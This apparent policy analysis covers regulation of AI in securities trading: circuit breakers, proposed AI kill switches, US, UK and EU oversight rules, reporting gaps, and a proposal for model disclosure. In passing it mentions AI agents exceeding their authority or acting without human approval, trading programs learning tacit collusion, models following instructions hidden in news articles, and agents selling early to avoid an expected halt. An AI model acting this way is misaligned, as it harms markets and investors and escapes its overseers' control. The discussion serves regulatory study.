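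ESMA's briefing also says, without giving figures, that some firms use advanced AI, which can include generative AI, to produce signals that ordinary algorithms then trade on, often with no human intervention. ESMA wants firms to account for these signals when setting their limits, and suggests retesting an algorithm after retraining its machine-learning parts. A series of small adjustments can add up to a new, untested strategy.

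The firms that regulators have examined appear to comply fairly well. The UK applies its own version of RTS 6, and the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms in its sample. At some of them, however, nobody was clearly responsible for the controls, or compliance staff barely understood how they worked. All ten firms trade their own money, so the review provides little evidence about hedge funds.

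### How a share's price can fall 20% without a pause

A trading pause imposed by an exchange protects the market even when every firm's own checks have failed. The US system, Limit Up-Limit Down, replaced the single-stock circuit breakers introduced after the 2010 Flash Crash, according to NYSE.

The system stops trades outside a band around a reference price, which is the average price over the previous five minutes. For larger companies' shares above $3, the band is 5% either side for most of the day. For most other shares above $3 it is 10%. The LULD Plan also describes what happens at the edge of the band. Suppose Harrow belongs to the large-company group and its reference price is $50:

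1. Nobody can trade Harrow below $47.50 or above $52.50.
2. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell falls to $47.50, a 15-second countdown begins.
3. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $47.50, or the sellers cancel, trading continues.
4. Otherwise, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

A sudden 5% fall therefore triggers a pause unless buyers step in. But the reference price follows the market down, so a steady fall can stay inside the band. When a price falls steadily for five minutes, its average over that period equals the price two and a half minutes ago. If Harrow loses 50 cents a minute, the average is only $1.25 above the current price. The reference price lags slightly more, because it changes only when the average differs from it by at least 1%.

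The table applies these rules to a fall from $50 that continues at 50 cents a minute, with trades spread evenly over time.

| Minutes since the fall began | Harrow's price | Reference price | Lowest price allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $47.50 |
| 5 | $47.50 | $49.01 | $46.55 |
| 10 | $45.00 | $46.60 | $44.27 |
| 15 | $42.50 | $43.88 | $41.68 |
| 20 | $40.00 | $41.31 | $39.24 |

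Harrow loses 20% of its value in 20 minutes without touching the band. With a 5% band, a steady fall generally has to exceed about 1.6% a minute to reach the edge. Fifty funds whose agents sell in small pieces could keep the fall slower than that, and the care each fund takes to limit its own price impact would help.

This isn't necessarily a flaw, because Harrow's price should fall if it has really lost its largest customer, and a gradual decline gives people time to look for bargains. The system prevents sudden price gaps but doesn't assess what a share is worth. It also operates only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and companies often publish bad news after the close.

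### A kill switch for the whole market

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden said that the Bank of England's simulation work could explore whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She offered no design and did not say who would operate such a switch, although Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* made the idea sound like a plan.

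A halt that applies only to AI traders, unlike one that applies to everyone, needs a definition of AI trading, which is hard to write. For example, the same mistake by the same model could lead to three orders to sell the same stock: one sent by an LLM agent, one sent by an ordinary program following a rule that an AI invented, and one typed by a manager who has just read an AI's advice. A switch that stopped only the first kind of order would miss most of what funds currently do with AI, while one that stopped all three would halt much of the market's trading.

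The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has noticed part of this problem. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. It also reports that 46% of UK financial firms in the detailed part of a survey had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, but they show how much a switch's coverage would depend on the level of autonomy at which regulators applied it. Labels would also discourage honesty, since a firm that accurately marked its orders as AI would be the first to lose access to the market.

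Stopping AI traders could also remove buyers. Suppose traders want to sell 100,000 Harrow shares in the next minute and buy 80,000, a shortfall of 20,000. AI agents account for 50,000 of the sales and 60,000 of the purchases. If the exchange blocks the agents, the remaining traders want to sell 50,000 shares but buy only 20,000. The shortfall grows to 30,000, even though half of the selling has stopped. This is a practical worry because the FCA calls algorithmic trading firms a major source of liquidity. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, an automatic freeze on AI agents prevented crashes, but the value traders who bought the falling shares were not AI agents and stayed in the market.

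Halting all traders avoids that problem. In 2010 the price of the main futures contract steadied just after a five-second pause in trading. But a longer halt prevents people who need cash, including funds facing margin calls, from selling in the halted market, so they may sell whatever still trades elsewhere.

Someone also has to decide when to halt trading. A price trigger is quick and hard to dispute, but exchanges already have those, and a price can't show whether AI is at fault. An official would need information from dozens of firms within minutes to establish that before acting. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop one of its own systems, and US regulators took almost five months to publish their full report on the Flash Crash. If London halted trading without strong evidence and New York stayed open, sellers could move to New York.

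Traders may also rush to sell before a halt, which economists call the magnet effect. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on its first and fourth days, both times within minutes of trading resuming after the pause. The authorities then suspended it. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including worries about China's economy and currency, so this doesn't prove the breaker caused the falls. But the market would close if it fell just two percentage points beyond the level that triggered the pause, so anyone who waited risked being unable to sell until the next day.

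The US thresholds are further apart. Trading halts after a 7% fall and again at 13%, and the market closes for the day only at 20%. In March 2020 trading halted four times at 7% but never at 13%. A kill switch that applied only to AI could cause a similar rush to sell, because an agent that expected officials to block it would have a good reason to sell first. Keeping the trigger secret might not help, since traders would then react to rumours.

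For now, a narrower kill switch looks more useful. EU rules already require firms that give clients direct access to be able to stop a single client's orders. Regulators would need to know before a crash which clients' systems relied on a faulty model. They could then ask for those systems to be stopped and leave other buyers in the market.

### What passes every check

Even a perfect set of limits can't prevent many funds from slowly building the same position. If fifty funds each buy Harrow shares 2,000 at a time until each owns $2 million worth, every order is small and every fund stays within its limit, but together they own $100 million of Harrow. Throttles and pauses can't create buyers when the funds eventually rush to sell, though they may slow the selling.

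Tacit collusion is even harder for these controls to detect. Two trading programs that have learned to hold back might each buy 17,500 shares when competition would lead them to buy 20,000. A size check flags only orders that are too large, so it would miss these smaller ones.

An order based on bad research can also pass pre-trade checks. Suppose an AI misreads Harrow's report and records backlog growth of 12% instead of 1.2%. The fund's order to buy 40,000 shares at $50 still has a normal price, a permitted size and a manager's approval, and the broker can see that the fund has the money.

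## What regulators require and what they can see

An order for 40,000 Harrow shares based on a misread backlog would also look normal to a regulator. Regulators have three powers that might still help. They can set duties for firms, such as testing the software that reads company reports. They can observe the whole market, and might notice that thirty funds have made the same mistake. They can also intervene by ordering a firm to stop or by suspending trading. The US, the UK and the EU all impose general duties that cover AI and have some emergency powers, but none of them routinely collects the information that would show which funds rely on the same model.

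### What a US fund manager must do

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes a fund manager a fiduciary, who must act in her client's interest. She owes a duty of care, which includes having a reasonable basis for her decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids her to put her own interests first. Firms registered with the SEC must also have written compliance policies, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. These rules don't mention AI, but they apply when firms use it. The SEC relied on general duties like these in its case against Two Sigma, whose staff could change live models without approval.

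Suppose the fund loses money on Harrow because its AI read 1.2% as 12%. One wrong figure would rarely breach the manager's duty of care, which doesn't require correct forecasts. The SEC would have a better case if the fund had never tested the software, or had falsely told investors that analysts checked every figure.

The manager owes these duties to her client, usually the fund itself, and not to other funds that own Harrow. If she expects fifty rivals' models to sell tomorrow, her duty to her client may be a reason to sell before they do.

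In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics". It would have made brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest when the technology they used with investors put the firm's interests first, as when an app nudges savers into trades that earn the broker a fee. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) complained that nobody had made the SEC justify the withdrawals. But the rule would have done little about systemic risk, because fifty funds that sell Harrow on the same model's advice may have no conflict of interest.

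FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, told its members in 2024 that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Its annual oversight report of December 2025 warned that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their user intended or take so many steps that nobody can audit them. FINRA suggested that firms consider human oversight and limits on what agents can do, but it wrote no new rules. An existing rule requires the people mainly responsible for designing a broker's share-trading algorithms to register with FINRA and pass an exam. If an agent writes the algorithm, the employee in charge of the agent presumably needs the qualification, though she may understand less of the code than someone who had written it. Hedge funds generally aren't FINRA members, so none of this applies to them directly.

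Some members of Congress doubt that existing law is enough. On June 23, 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led a letter to the SEC's chairman about brokers that let customers' AI agents trade. They asked what protections exist and what legal responsibilities fall on brokers, AI developers and "AI agents themselves", according to *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), a press release from Foster's office. They also asked whether Congress might need to act, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). The letter concerns ordinary investors, but funds that rent a model face the same question about its developer's responsibilities. An AI agent can't pay a fine or compensate anyone, so making it responsible would leave an injured investor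 with nothing unless a person or a company also had to pay.

### Bank guidance that no longer covers new AI

US banks have had much more detailed advice on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. From 2011 they followed SR 11-7, guidance in which the Federal Reserve advised them to keep a list of their models, test each one before use, monitor it afterwards and have independent people challenge its assumptions. A bank that followed this advice would have had a good chance of catching a model that read 1.2% as 12%.

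On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators rescinded SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk management, and issued a replacement. The FDIC expects the replacement to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). According to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), the new text sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face "supervisory criticism" for that alone.

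The replacement guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quotes the regulators as calling these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". According to the consultancy Protiviti, the agencies promised to ask the public for information about AI models. Until they publish more, banks have no official guidance on using an AI agent to write a regression that predicts loan losses, although the regression itself is covered.

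Neither version binds most hedge funds, because the agencies that wrote them supervise banks. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) is addressed to bank chief executives and examiners, and can affect a hedge fund only indirectly. If a bank uses a conventional model to decide how much collateral a fund must post, the guidance covers that model but not the AI that chose the fund's shares. A fund may copy the banks' methods, and its investors may insist on it, but bank examiners will not check whether it follows them.

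### A named manager in the UK

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes a named person responsible for each important part of a financial firm. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* explains that these senior managers must be able to show they took reasonable steps to oversee their areas. They may delegate the work to staff, suppliers or complex technology, but they remain accountable for it. Firms covered by the UK's algorithmic trading rules must also certify each year that the people who approve their algorithms are fit for the job.

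In November 2026 the FCA set out what it expects of firms that use AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. Regulated firms remain fully responsible even when another company supplies the AI, and senior managers answer for the models in their area, according to Stan's *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026). Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* applies the same principle to fund managers. A manager who approved the Harrow trade in London therefore could not shift responsibility to the model's developer.

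The regime gives an investigator a specific person to question, which the US rules do less directly. But the FCA can't punish a senior manager just because something went wrong in her area. It has to prove that she failed to take reasonable steps, and nobody has settled what is reasonable for a frontier model that even its developer can't fully explain. Fifty managers who each had their model tested, had a second person check unusual figures and kept records would probably all avoid punishment, even if their funds then all sold Harrow on the same morning. The regime also covers only firms that the UK authorises, so a fund run from New York can trade London shares without naming a responsible manager.

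### Why the EU AI Act says little about trading

The EU passed the most ambitious AI law of the three, the AI Act, in 2024. It sets detailed requirements that depend on a system's risk category, whereas the UK relies on principles, as A-Team Insight notes. The high-risk list includes two financial uses: judging whether a person is creditworthy, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Trading is not on the list, so an AI that invests money faces less strict rules under the Act than one that decides on loan applications, regardless of the amounts involved.

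The list makes sense given the law's main purpose, which is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A rejected borrower is harmed directly and personally, while a market crash spreads harm across many people.

The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which here means large-scale harm from a model's capabilities, for example to public health or security. A developer could in principle consider whether its model might destabilise markets, but it can't see its customers' positions or leverage. The EU's detailed duties on AI trading come from its algorithmic trading rules, which don't cover shared models and generally apply to brokers and trading firms rather than fund managers.

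### What the reports leave out

Regulators can't check whether firms share a model unless somebody tells them which models the firms use. They already collect a lot of other information. The table shows what the main records would reveal about a fund's purchase of Harrow.

| Record | Who can see it | What it shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form PF (US) | Regulators only | A large hedge fund's borrowing, lenders and broad exposures | Which AI model it uses, for what, and with what freedom |
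| Form 13F (US) | Everyone | Large managers' holdings of US-listed shares at the end of each quarter, up to 45 days late | Short positions, and why the manager bought anything |
| Consolidated Audit Trail (US) | Regulators only | The path of every share and options order, with the time, broker and account | What made the decision; futures |
| Transaction reports (EU and UK) | Regulators only | The price, time and parties, and a code for any algorithm that the reporting firm used | What kind of algorithm it was |

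The algorithm code in the last row comes closest to what a regulator would need. But a ten-line rule and a frontier model get the same sort of code, so a regulator can't tell from it which kind of technology was used. If a person and an algorithm both took part in executing a trade, the firm decides which was primarily responsible and reports only that one. Fund managers generally don't file these reports, so when a hedge fund buys Harrow through a broker, the broker's report identifies the fund but not the software that chose the shares.

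Investigators could use these records to work out who sold Harrow and when, as they did for index futures after the 2010 crash, but not to find out that thirty of the sellers had asked the same model the same question. The pending changes to Form PF would not help much either, since they concern strategies, exposures and borrowing. The SEC has also repeatedly postponed those changes, as the House Democrats pointed out.

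Regulators learn about firms' use of AI mainly from surveys and conversations. The UK's 2026 survey was voluntary, and only about 100 firms completed the full version, according to Whittaker (2026) in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. The Bank of England also discusses AI with market participants, including firms it does not regulate. Such meetings help regulators understand a new practice but not measure how many funds have adopted it.

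Without a standard question, outsiders can establish little about how firms use AI, as the case of Bridgewater shows. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Yet the trade press had described Bridgewater's AI fund as one in which AI runs the whole process from idea to executed trade. Both accounts could be right if "decide" means different things in them. A single question on a form, asking whether a person approves each order, each signal or neither, would clear this up.

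### Two international bodies, neither with binding powers

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main economies, has studied AI's risks to financial stability the longest. In November 2024 it listed four: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated trading, cyberattacks and weak control of models and data. In October 2025 it examined how authorities could monitor these risks and found that many were still at an early stage of doing so, with gaps in their data and no shared definitions. Adding up their counts of AI agents, for example, would mean little if regulators in London included coding assistants and those in Frankfurt did not.

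On June 10, 2026, the FSB opened a consultation on sound practices for firms that adopt AI and called on them to create safeguards, PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reported. The 12 practices cover areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management, according to Business Quarter. National regulators decide whether to turn them into rules. The practices would help with the misread backlog, because a firm that tests its models should catch more errors. They would do less about correlated selling, because fifty well-governed funds can still use the same model.

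The FSB's most urgent AI worry is cyberattacks rather than trading agents. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyberattacks were a greater concern than any other threat to stability, according to *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee looked more directly at the whole market in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, published in December 2025. Cecchetti and colleagues described how AI could worsen familiar weaknesses such as leverage and common exposures. Similar models could lead firms into the same positions, speed could leave less time to respond, and opacity could hide the problem from supervisors. The group suggested recalibrating capital and liquidity requirements, improving circuit breakers, updating the rules on market abuse and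 labelling financial products that use AI. It also wanted supervisors to have more computing power and expert staff.

These recommendations come from academic advisers, and the board itself can only issue warnings and recommendations. The labels would also need more detail than an investor is likely to want, because a supervisor needs to know which model a fund uses and for which decisions. The label "This fund uses AI" would soon apply to nearly every fund.

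### What regulators could do in a crisis

Regulators can intervene without new AI laws. The table leaves out the exchanges' automatic halts.

| Place | Power | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| US | The SEC can suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days | Stops buyers as well as sellers |
| US | The Financial Stability Oversight Council can put a large nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision | Slow, and the council has never used it on a hedge fund |
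| UK | The FCA can order an authorised firm to stop an activity | It has to know which firm |
| UK | The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can recommend action to regulators | The regulators can decline if they explain why |
| EU | National regulators can suspend trading or order a firm to stop a practice | Authorities in several countries may have to coordinate |
| EU | National regulators can cap borrowing by funds whose managers they supervise | They have to justify it on grounds of stability |

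Few of these powers suit a crash that lasts half an hour. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that if the Bank of England spotted a problem with AI in markets, it would tend to raise it first with the firms involved and then with regulators, as Commons reported. That is sensible for a risk that builds up over months, but it would be far too slow in another Flash Crash. The FCA hopes to act faster by becoming an "agentic regulator" that uses AI to analyse firms' activities, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. It would still need data on what firms' own AI is doing.

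The cap on borrowing may be the most useful of these powers, because a regulator can apply it before a crash and without knowing whether AI is involved. In the earlier leverage example, a 5% fall forced a fund with leverage of four to sell six times as much as a fund with the same capital and leverage of two. Ireland's central bank has used the power twice, for reasons unrelated to AI, on property funds in 2022 and on funds that held British government bonds in 2024.

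### The argument in Britain

British politicians and regulators have argued in public about whether this is enough. Hall, whose evidence came first, told the committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. He described the Bank's job as monitoring whether AI was developing as expected and looking for risks it had missed.

In January 2026 the committee accused the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on what senior managers must do. It also wanted stress tests designed for AI-driven market shocks, and a decision on which AI and cloud suppliers to oversee.

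The Bank rejected the charge on April 1. Its letter, signed by Sarah Breeden, listed years of surveys, discussion papers, roundtables and joint work with the industry. The Bank said firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk, but that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". It agreed stress tests were valuable and described scenario analysis of AI's effects on the economy, AI scenarios in cyber tests and the simulated market of Project Logos. It did not promise the separate exercise for firms that the committee had requested.

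Part of the Bank's defence was weak. It cited a 2022 consultation in which many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely, and noted that the industry had welcomed its approach. This is good evidence that the rules don't hinder firms, but little evidence that they protect anyone else.

Three months later, in her June speech to central bankers in Sintra, Breeden herself put the doubt more plainly, saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She added that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic", and that regulators might need more sophisticated forms of governance and accountability. For Breeden, the question was now both whether firms could use models well and whether the system could "observe and contain" the resulting behaviour. The speech was consistent with the April letter, which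 included a promise to keep the approach under review, but in it Breeden conceded more of the committee's point.

The FCA stayed closer to its original position. *The Mills Review* (FCA, 2026) found that risks shift from single firms to the whole system as AI gains autonomy, yet advised against rushing to write rules. It judged the overall framework sound and proposed no AI rulebook, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). In October the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good practice and areas for improvement. This partly provides the guidance the committee wanted, though examples leave firms more room for interpretation than a statement of what the rules require.

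The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) followed on November 26. It found that firms still made limited use of agents in systemically important functions and called for safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority, Business Quarter reports. It also warned that agents could strain markets even when each one works as its owner intended. The report gave prominence to the risk from the debt that finances AI as well. It estimated that large technology firms would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

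The record so far favours Hall on the narrow question of AI trading. Thirteen months after he gave evidence, the Bank still found limited use, and nobody had documented a crash caused by AI agents. The committee had a stronger case on preparation, because the Bank itself says the risk could grow quickly, and a voluntary survey every two years is a slow way to detect that growth.

### Should AI have its own rules?

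Supporters of technology-neutral rules say the law should address harm, whatever caused it. An order for 4 million shares instead of 40,000 does the same damage whether a trader or an AI agent sent it, so the size limit should be the same. Neutral rules also mean regulators don't have to define AI. The SEC's 2023 proposal covered technology that predicts or guides investment behaviour, and critics complained that this could include a spreadsheet. A narrower definition might have missed the trading agents that appeared soon afterwards.

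A rule that doesn't mention technology can still assume that a person makes the decisions. US cartel law requires an agreement, and accountability regimes depend on finding a manager who could have acted differently. Nobody may be at fault under such rules when two programs learn, without communicating, to hold back from competing, or when fifty well-run funds sell on similar advice. Regulators can also exclude new technology from a rule that was meant to be general. The US bank guidance was supposed to cover all kinds of models, but they excluded generative AI from it.

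Supporters of AI-specific rules argue that some failures rarely occur with older software. A rented model can change overnight under the same name, follow instructions hidden in a news article or give rival funds the same wrong answer. A general duty to have adequate systems doesn't explicitly require a fund to test for any of these. Opponents usually reply that detailed rules go out of date quickly and that firms follow the wording instead of thinking about the risk. The AI Act supports that objection, because it names credit scoring and insurance but not trading.

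A reasonable compromise is to keep firms' duties neutral and make their reporting specific. An outdated question on a form does much less harm than an outdated ban, and a confidential answer does not cost an honest fund its access to the market. Large funds could report five things:

- the AI models they use, with the version and supplier
- the tasks each model does, from reading news to placing orders
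- whether a person approves each order, each signal or neither
- roughly how much money depends on each model
- what the fund would do if it lost the model

Suppose fifty funds each own $2 million of Harrow, and the reports show that thirty of them use the same model to score news. Those thirty own $60 million of Harrow, or 1.2 million shares at $50. If 200,000 shares trade on a normal day, their holdings equal six days' trading. The regulator would know which model to test with a false headline, and which funds to call if the model failed. It still wouldn't know whether the thirty would sell together, because their prompts and mandates may differ.

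The form should ask for every model a fund used during the quarter, with dates. A quarterly report that asked only which models a fund was using on June 30 would have shown no Fable 5 users, because Anthropic had not yet restored the model.
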